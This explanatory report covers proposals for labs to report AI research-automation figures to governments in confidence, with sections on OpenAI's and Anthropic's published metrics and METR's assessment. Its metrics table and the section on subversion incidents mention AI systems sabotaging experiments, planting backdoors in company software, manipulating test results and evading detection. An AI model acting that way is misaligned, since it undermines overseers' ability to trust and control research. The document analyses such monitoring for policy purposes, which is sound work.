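# Confidential government reporting of how fast AI is speeding up AI research

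## Why would a government want labs' internal figures, and why in confidence?

AI research automation means using AI systems to do parts of AI development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that develop the most capable models (labs) already do this daily, and some intend to automate the research completely. OpenAI, for example, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Labs have internal figures on how much of their research AI does and how much AI speeds it up. Governments want those figures as early warning, because faster research leaves less time to prepare for what it produces. Labs fear that rivals will learn from the figures. Confidential reporting is a proposed compromise in which a company gives its figures to a government body that promises not to reveal the company's secrets.

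### What AI does in AI research

AI research is the scientific and engineering work of developing and improving AI systems, including making them safe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages. First, researchers come up with ideas and decide which deserve attention. They then design experiments to test those ideas, which mostly means writing code and assembling data. Next they run the experiments, which for a large model involves spreading the work over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Finally, they analyse the results, which lead to new ideas.

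AI has helped most visibly with coding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from labs, government and universities. One researcher there said a model did in 30 minutes, on well-chosen tasks, what would have taken him hours. A lab employee described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Models also filter training data and grade other models' answers on a massive scale. This evidence is more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

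It is less clear whether AI can also choose what to work on. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models improved on the starting result by 97%. Two human researchers improved on it by 23% in a similar time, five to seven days. But when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new tests for its staff to use, the staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting.

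METR tracks how fast AI models are improving with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human testers took, that the model completes at a given success rate. According to Newsroom America, time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in November with tasks that take humans far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

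### Automation and acceleration

Research acceleration is how much faster AI progress goes because AI does part of the research. It can lag a long way behind automation. Take a project of 100 days, 50 of them spent coding and 50 on everything else. AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it now takes 5 days. The other 50 days remain, the project takes 55, and the whole goes 100/55, or about 1.8, times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

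1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at one half, even instantaneous coding only doubles the speed. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, relies on the same limit in a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute. If half of the work is not coding and nothing can substitute for it, faster coding can at most double output.

"Nothing can stand in for it" is a strong condition. A team that can produce code with almost no effort can try ten rough experiments where it once deliberated over one, using plentiful labour to make up for scarce judgement. But experiments also need computing power, which AI labour does not supply. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a chain: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort yields better models. Any link can be weak. Davidson reads the roughly twofold speed-up seen so far as ruling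 out the strictest claims that computing power limits progress, though it could still become the limit later. He also attributes some of the recent speed to the success of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which made progress easier. That part would not count as acceleration by AI. IFP allows that even full automation might only keep the existing trend going.

If a government asks a lab how much of its research AI does and treats the answer as a measure of speed, it will misread the answer. The literature adds to the confusion by using "automation" in two senses. Chan and colleagues define it as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research, while Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress. A lab where AI wrote nearly all the code but research moved no faster would be highly automated under the first definition and not automated under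 the second.

### Why the evidence sits inside the companies

A government would want internal figures partly because labs often use a new model in their own research before releasing it, so outsiders are testing older models than the labs are using. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford's point that the recent acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are counted. An observer without data on those models could have concluded in good faith that there was no acceleration. IFP notes that in August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarking put its newest models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

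Faster model releases would not reveal other evidence, because it concerns the organisation and how its people work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the company's case relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. The risk report gave readers summaries of this evidence. Toner and colleagues say the public's information about research automation depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

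Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and outsiders use to score models, are a poor substitute for labs' internal figures. Chan and colleagues point out that they mainly cover software engineering and reveal little about how well models generate or rank ideas. A high score also doesn't show how much time a model saves once people have to fit it into real work and check its output, or how many of its mistakes they miss. This problem has grown as models have improved, because training works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and those are also the easiest to turn into tests. It may take months, by contrast, to tell whether a new research direction is any good.

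The time-horizon estimate has these limits too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore decent evidence of how fast models are improving on tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence of what a model can do for a lab at a given time.

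Public data can understate progress because it leaves out unreleased models, but it can also overstate progress because benchmarks test on tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam could show this overstatement only because the two companies had chosen to publish their figures.

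### What a government could do with early warning

Toner and colleagues put first the danger of "major strategic surprise", in which research speeds up sharply inside a company, few effects show outside, and then very capable systems suddenly appear. Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that it justifies preparing now. They also thought automation raises risk well short of that extreme, because people inside the lab understand and control less of the research, and everyone outside has less time to notice new abilities and respond.

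With some months' notice of models that help attackers, a government could strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, tighten the protection of the models themselves, or expand the staff who test them. Chan and colleagues list further decisions that depend on such data, including whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research and where to set regulatory thresholds. IFP wants thresholds fixed in advance, so that a lab that crosses one has incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Somebody would have to know when a lab had crossed a threshold, and IFP says policymakers are "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" these changes. Some of the demand for government capacity comes from the labs' own staff, more than 1,300 of whom signed a letter in July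 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

A government would benefit from learning in March rather than September that a lab's research has doubled in speed, even without knowing whether progress will plateau or explode. Toner and colleagues concede that new data may not settle that question. The two sides hold different assumptions about how research works, and a steady rise in automation fits both predictions for quite a while.

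### Who would see the figures, and for what purpose

The public, government and outside assessors each have a claim to see the figures. Publishing them would inform voters and independent researchers, but also every competitor. Government here means officials or legislators who receive material that the public does not. Outside assessors such as METR examine a lab's internal evidence by agreement and publish what the agreement allows. Chan and colleagues suggest that commercial sensitivity may warrant limiting some figures to auditors or key government decision makers. They recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, potentially as industry-wide aggregates (totals or averages over several companies).

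A dispute between Anthropic and the chair of a British parliamentary committee shows why the choice of audience matters. Anthropic had let METR study how far AI was speeding up its research, and then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked for the full text. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White called the redacted material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply of the same title and the same day, recognised the case against publication and asked for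 the report in confidence by 11 December. An outside assessor had already seen the evidence, and both sides accepted a case for keeping it from the public, but they had not agreed on whether the committee should see it in confidence.

How a government uses the reports matters as much as who sees them. In statistical use, it uses them only to describe the companies that file as a group, never to decide anything about one of them. In supervisory use, it uses a company's own report to question, inspect or take action on that company. The industry-wide aggregates that Chan and colleagues propose suit statistical use. Byrne's request is closer to supervision, since the committee wants to scrutinise one named company.

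Each use has an advantage that the other lacks. Suppose five labs report accelerations of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 3. The average is about 1.6, which looks like moderate progress across the industry and hides the one company that has tripled its speed, which is the company an early-warning system is meant to find. Supervisory use would find it, provided the company answered candidly. But a company that expects its figure to bring inspectors has a motive to choose the calculation that gives the least alarming result, and the present definitions are loose enough that it could do so without lying.

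### What a lab has to fear

The first reason the labs give for withholding information is that publishing it would help their rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and White repeated the argument to Parliament. The argument is self-interested, but it is also partly about the public interest, because if publication did help every other lab move faster, it would take away some of the time that early warning was meant to provide. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the withheld material would speed up rivals and how much would merely embarrass the company or weaken its position. Byrne took the refusal as a sign that labs put competition ahead of public safety.

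Foreign spies could steal the figures even if they were never published. A government office that collected them from every leading lab would give spies a single target instead of several, and the figures could show which company or line of research was most worth stealing. IFP already wants US intelligence agencies to counter threats against American AI companies, and agreed security guidelines for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

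Confidentiality does not protect a lab from regulators, because they would see the figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Under such a law, regulators would use a lab's acceleration figure to check whether it was within the limit. A lab might accept this if every competitor had to report on the same terms, but resist it if it alone had volunteered its figure.

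Investors have become a more pressing concern now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Shareholders who bought in expecting rapid progress could be disappointed by a low figure, or could see a high one as making new restrictions more likely. Anyone who saw the figure before other investors did could profit from it.

Press coverage can leave out a figure's qualifications. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers METR's original time-horizon chart often misinterpreted and says that the assessment of Anthropic set off fears of full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing that investigation but, in the same article, backed a call for Congress to subpoena the company for the remaining information. Other labs deciding whether to admit outside investigators will have noticed both the praise and the call for a subpoena.

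## Which figures would be reported, and what would each tell a rival?

The risk to a lab depends on which figures it reports. A staff survey on the usefulness of AI tools would give a competitor almost nothing to act on, but a record of how much computing power (compute) went into training last month could reveal an upcoming product launch. Chan and colleagues propose 14 figures for tracking AI research automation and its effects, and judge how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

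| Figure | What it measures | How a lab would collect it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research benchmarks | AI scores on research tasks, such as replicating papers | Experiment | High | Low |
| 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Experiment | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often a lab's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research | Experiment | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
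| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendency and ability of models to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Experiment | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score | Experiment | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Survey | High | Low |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Survey | Low to moderate | High |
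| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of work, tracked by software | Monitoring | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI's work | Share of AI-generated code and analysis that turns out faulty | Monitoring | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research | Monitoring | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Company records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
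| 12. Distribution of compute | Compute used for each activity, from training to serving customers | Company records | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Compute's share of spending | Compute costs as a percentage of research spending | Company records | High | Moderate |
| 14. AI permissions | What AI systems may do, and with how much human approval | Company records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

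The ratings are judgements, each supported by a sentence or two of reasoning, and "sensitivity" covers several harms. Publishing researchers' salaries could bring public criticism and resentment between colleagues. Tests in which AI alone beats teams of humans and AI could make people fear for their jobs. Time-tracking software raises privacy worries among employees. None of this helps a competitor build a better model, though a lab might cite any of it as a reason for secrecy.

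Chan and colleagues suggest reporting four figures to governments confidentially: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. These include the only two figures they rate highly sensitive. That makes sense, since labs may publish the harmless ones anyway.

But none of the four figures measures research acceleration. The paper classifies them as tracking either how far automation has gone or how much oversight it needs. Compute efficiency is the most direct measure of progress on the list. If a lab needs half as much compute as a year ago to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. This figure doesn't show whether AI, better human ideas or larger training runs produced the gain, but a government worried about speed has good reason to ask for it too. The paper rates the figure's sensitivity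 as low to moderate, and lower still when aggregated across the industry.

### AI in high-stakes decisions

Chan and colleagues would have staff answer a short survey, perhaps as part of the sign-off, each time a lab makes a high-stakes research decision such as launching a large training run, dividing compute between teams or deploying a model. Staff would report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes, and whether it flagged a risk that changed the outcome. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it.

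If a lab fills in one form for every major training run, the number and dates of the forms would be enough to show a rival how often the lab trains and when each run started. If the answers also showed that staff now accept most of a model's recommendations about which experiments deserve compute, the rival would know that AI can do this job well enough for a leading lab to rely on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list such knowledge among the ways that lagging companies catch up, since they can concentrate their efforts on what they know is possible.

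A quarterly summary would let the lab hide how many compute allocations it made and when. It could report only that staff adopted AI's recommendation unchanged in 40% of them, up from 25%. The summary would still reveal AI's growing part in these decisions, because that is what the government wants to know. The figure is also not very reliable, since two researchers may describe the same help differently, and some may play down AI's part to protect their reputations. A high figure would also not show that the decisions were good.

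### Incidents of AI subverting research

This figure covers incidents during real work rather than staged tests, such as an AI system sabotaging an experiment, planting a backdoor in the company's software or manipulating test results. The lab would record what the system attempted and when, which model it was, what task it had, how much autonomy it had, how the lab caught it and how much damage it did or could have done. The lab would also assess whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

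A rival who saw the complete record would learn about the lab's unreleased models and the work it trusts them with. The record would be more useful to an attacker, who could see which safeguards had failed. Customers might also lose confidence in the lab's products.

A rival would learn much less from a bare count of incidents, but a government could do little with it. If a lab reports 4 incidents one quarter and 12 the next, its models may be behaving worse, it may be running three times as many of them, or its monitoring may have improved. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems may evade detection, so the true number could be much higher than the reported one.

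Reporting incidents as a rate would adjust for the number of systems at work. But a lab that reported both the count and the rate would reveal how heavily it uses AI in research. For example, 12 incidents at a rate of 3 per million tasks would mean that its systems had done 4 million tasks. Reporting the rate and the severity of the incidents, without the count, would be more useful to a government and reveal less about the lab.

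### Where the compute goes

Rivals could most directly exploit the figures on how a lab distributes its compute. A lab would report how much it used for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference (running models for its own staff and research agents) and for external deployment (running them for customers). Growth in internal inference is the sign of automation, especially when it outpaces growth in external deployment, because a lab that is simply growing will probably use more compute for both.

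The training categories are the most revealing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, with GPT-5 as an exception. A competitor who saw OpenAI's training compute rise by that much could reasonably expect a new generation. It would probably have some time to respond, because companies pay for most of a model's development months before release. Denain and Wu account for this delay by matching each period's spending to models released a quarter later. A few months' notice is enough to bring forward a launch or prepare a price cut. The inference can fail, however, as a rival waiting for the usual jump in compute would have missed GPT-5.

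A finer breakdown could also show how a lab divides its compute between the final training runs that produce its released models and finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimated this split from outside the labs. They took research compute spending from the share-offering documents of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They then estimated the cost of training each released model by dividing the number of calculations its training took by the number a chip performs in an hour of realistic use, and multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

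A rival would struggle to learn much from those percentages. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Without its family of video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the others.

A rival could save money by knowing which experiments succeeded, but totals and percentages don't reveal that. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about $4.5 billion of it on things other than final runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor who knew the results could avoid much of that spending.

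### Compute's share of research spending

Chan and colleagues define this figure, which they call the capital share, as

compute share = (compute costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100%,

where total research spending includes staff, compute and everything else. As AI takes over work that people used to do, money should move from salaries to compute. Labs already have the numbers for budgeting and tax. The paper rates the sensitivity as moderate, because the share shows the basic structure of spending but no techniques or capabilities.

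A rival can turn the percentage into dollars if it has an estimate of the lab's spending on research compute. Suppose a lab reports that compute makes up 80% of its research spending, and an outside analyst estimates that it spends $20 billion a year on research compute. Its total research spending is then $20 billion ÷ 0.8, or $25 billion, which leaves $5 billion for staff and all other costs. If public profiles suggest that the lab has 5,000 researchers, they cost at most $1 million each on average. A rival could use that ceiling in deciding what to offer them.

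The answer is only as accurate as the outside estimate of the compute bill. If the true bill could be anywhere from $15 billion to $25 billion, the remainder could be from $3.75 billion to $6.25 billion. The lab could add to the uncertainty by reporting the share as a range. With $20 billion of compute and a share "between 75% and 85%", the remainder lies between about $3.5 billion and $6.7 billion, so a rival would still learn its rough size.

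Outside estimates are getting better. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports the company's own breakdown of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Chan and colleagues gave their moderate rating months before that filing, and a precise compute share now reveals more than the rating suggests about a company whose research compute is nearly public.

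The compute share is also a limited measure of automation, because it can rise for other reasons. A lab that spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on staff and other costs has a share of 60%. If over a year it quadruples the first and doubles the second, to $240 million and $80 million, the share rises to 75%. That would happen even if AI did no more of the research than before and all the extra compute went into larger training runs. Changes in chip prices or waste could also raise the share. The distribution of compute would help to separate these explanations, which is an argument for collecting both figures.

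### Four levels of detail

The same signal can reach a government in more or less revealing forms. The least detailed is a trend: whether something is rising or falling. Next comes a ratio between two quantities, then an absolute amount in dollars, calculations or incidents. The most revealing is a method, meaning how the lab does something. With invented numbers, the four figures might look like this:

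| Figure | Trend | Ratio | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part is growing | Staff adopted 40% of AI recommendations unchanged | 30 decisions followed AI advice | The memos and the reasons for each decision |
| Subversion incidents | Serious incidents are becoming more frequent | 3 per million AI tasks | 12 incidents | What the AI attempted and how the lab caught it |
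| Distribution of compute | Internal inference is growing faster than external | Internal inference is a third of external | Calculations used for each activity | Which experiments the lab ran |
| Compute's share of spending | The share is rising | 80% | $20 billion on compute, $5 billion on the rest | Which research projects the money paid for |

Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with detailed, sensitive information for the government and more general reporting for the public. The levels can be used to divide information between the tiers. A government might receive ratios and some amounts, while the public sees only trends. Labs could keep their methods private unless an incident calls for an investigation.

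The ordering is only a rough guide to how dangerous each figure would be to disclose, though. A rival who knows either quantity in a ratio can calculate the other, as the $25 billion example shows. A trend can reveal just as much. If a lab sets its training compute at 100 for the first quarter, then reports 110 for the second and 900 for the third, a rival can tell that it is training a large new model even though it has disclosed no amounts.

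The choice of ratio therefore matters as much as the level. Suppose a lab uses 10 units of compute for internal inference, 30 for customers and 60 for training and experiments. Internal inference is 10% of the total. If training and experiments triple to 180 units while the rest stays the same, that share falls to 4.5%. A government might mistake the drop for a retreat from automation, while a rival might correctly infer a big training run. The ratio of internal to external inference stays at one third throughout. It is closer to what Chan and colleagues want to measure, and it doesn't reveal the coming model.

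The ratio could also reveal what a company spends on internal inference, because rivals can estimate what it spends on serving customers. If Anthropic had reported a ratio of one third for the first half of 2026, anyone with its filing could have worked out that internal inference cost less than about $1 billion. That figure would still be much less useful to a competitor than the date of the next model.

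### How long a figure stays sensitive

A coming model stops being secret when it is released, and models do not earn money for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A competitor who learned today what Anthropic was training a year ago would mostly learn about models that customers have already replaced with newer ones.

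Absolute amounts stay useful for longer than they seem to, because a rival who knows the growth rate can update an old figure. If a lab's compute spending grows fourfold in a year, the rival can double a figure from six months ago to estimate the current one. A method may stay useful longest, until competitors discover it themselves or learn it from publications, rumours or close study of the lab's models. No fixed delay suits all of these, since six months might be ample for the timing of a training run but far too short for a training technique.

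Delay weakens early warning. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a report that arrives six months late describes models that could handle tasks only about a third as long as the lab's current models can. Any regular report involves some delay. If labs file quarterly, a month after the quarter ends, the government learns at the end of April about a change made on 2 January.

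The obvious compromise is to report the figures to the government promptly and publish them later. Officials would still get early warning, while competitors who rely on the published figures would see only outdated numbers. The drawback for independent researchers is that they could check the government's interpretation of events only months after it had acted. A publication delay also would not protect figures that leak or are stolen from the government's files.

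### What the figures can miss

Chan and colleagues admit that many of their figures measure automation that has already happened. Even if labs reported them instantly, there might be little time to intervene once a trend looked alarming. Headcount is one of these figures, and Toner and colleagues point out that if AI takes over research quickly, a lab could sideline its human researchers before its hiring and firing changed. Benchmarks can give earlier notice, because a model has to be capable of a task before a lab can hand it over, but they are a poor guide to when the lab will do so.

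Labs may also define the same figure differently, which can change the result substantially. Epoch AI used share-offering documents to break down 2025 spending by MiniMax and Z.ai. Apart from the cost of running models for customers, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute, $48 million on staff and $86 million on other things over nine months. Z.ai spent $183 million, $72 million and $48 million on the same categories over six months. The staff figures cover each whole company, so any compute share calculated from them is rough. If only compute and staff are counted, compute makes up 75% of MiniMax's spending and 72% of Z.ai's. Including other costs lowers the shares to 51% and 60%, which makes Z.ai's the higher of the two.

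An average of shares that labs had calculated in different ways would be worthless. Chan and colleagues think tax law could help, because it already has standard definitions of research spending. Compute categories have no such standard. When an AI agent runs experiments overnight, one lab might log the compute as experimentation and another as internal inference, which is the category meant to reveal automation. A government would have to settle such cases before the first report, then revise the rules as research changed.

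The hardest problem to fix is that the speed of research may depend on the last few tasks that people still do. Suppose AI does its share of the research 100 times faster than people would, and people do the rest at the old pace. When AI's share rises from 80% to 90%, research as a whole goes from about 5 to about 9 times its original speed. When the share rises from 90% to 100%, it goes from about 9 to 100 times. The reported share rises by ten points in both cases. Other limits would also slow real research, but a government watching for a large jump in automation could miss the increase that speeds up research the most.

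Chan and colleagues give high-level research direction as an example of such a last task. Of their four figures for government, only the survey of high-stakes decisions covers it directly, and they rate that figure highly sensitive and fairly hard to collect. Toner and colleagues suggest another way to measure it, which is to compare the compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people. A lab could report this as a single ratio without describing the experiments.

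## What do labs publish now, and what do they hold back?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish many figures on research automation. Most measure how much staff use AI and how much work it produces, which are only loosely related to how much AI speeds up research. The best public estimate of research acceleration comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but removed most of the evidence behind them.

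### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, here mostly by writing and running code. OpenAI counted every eight hours of agent running time as a workday, including the time of agents that other agents started. The ratio is therefore 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. A researcher who leaves four agents running for a little over six hours reaches that total, whether or not the agents accomplish anything. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

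The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would inflate the success rates if agents fail more often at tasks that are hard to judge.

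The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

A second OpenAI report, in November, gave some support to that expectation. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the report's charts as showing that researchers' use of coding tools had grown about tenfold since July, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large speed-up from AI at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have had a similar effect. The argument is somewhat persuasive, but OpenAI's researchers may be running better experiments instead of more of them, or may have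 run short of compute.

The September report also shows how easily a company can disclose more than it appears to. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI published only percentages, but they are enough to estimate Astra's share of this compute. If Astra had 100 units before the restriction, it lost 59.2 and the other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. Since those 50 units were a 17.2% increase, the other models had started with about 293, so Astra had been using roughly a quarter of the total.

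OpenAI has commercial reasons to publish some of these figures. It repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *the work now within reach*, an essay on its business, as an example of what more capable models let customers do. That doesn't make the number wrong, but a company is more willing to publish a figure that also advertises its product.

### Anthropic's figures

The best-known figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of that code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. For instance, if Claude uses twelve lines where an engineer would have written eight,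 an eightfold rise in lines is only a 5.3-fold rise in what the code does. The baseline also varies, since the article's introduction compares today's output with that of 2021–2025, a period that includes the first year of rapid growth.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude tasks worth doing only because AI reduced the effort involved. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible. METR (2026) had doubts about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because of its sample size and framing.

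Two of Anthropic's tests are closer to research itself. In one, a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI model as much as it can. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The other test measures judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's answer to be better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the results show that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement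 than researchers.

In September, Anthropic published further measures (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to Antipov (2026), in *OpenAI и Anthropic придумали спидометр для ИИ*, Claude did most of the work in less than 1% of AI development tasks in February and in 26% by August. In more than 90% of the tasks, it either helped actively or did most of the work. The company found no research that Claude had done entirely without people. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code in May, so its share of the code greatly overstates how much of the whole job it had taken over.

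### Two ways to measure speed

In late 2026 both companies also published measurements of how fast their models are improving, whatever the cause. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of perplexity for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki argues that the measure is useful because new abilities have tended to appear as perplexity fell.

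Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own measurements and argued against relying on this one number. Perplexity captures what a model learns in pretraining, the first stage, when it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can greatly improve a model's coding or mathematics without changing the pretraining result. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining result but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining would therefore push labs towards getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Labs could also find better training methods while they waited.

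The two companies' results aren't comparable, because each used its own test data. Antipov adds that Google has published nothing similar. To compare labs, a government would have to give them all the same test, using text that none of them had trained on.

AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that the companies also disagree about the threshold for slowing down. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself is trying out a 14-day wait. OpenAI responded with two safety principles for the industry. Without an agreed threshold, readers can disagree about whether the same published trend is a reason to pause or ordinary progress.

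### What METR concluded about Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the terms. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic also shared the private version of its August risk report. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

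METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends a good deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
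| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the index understates their abilities.

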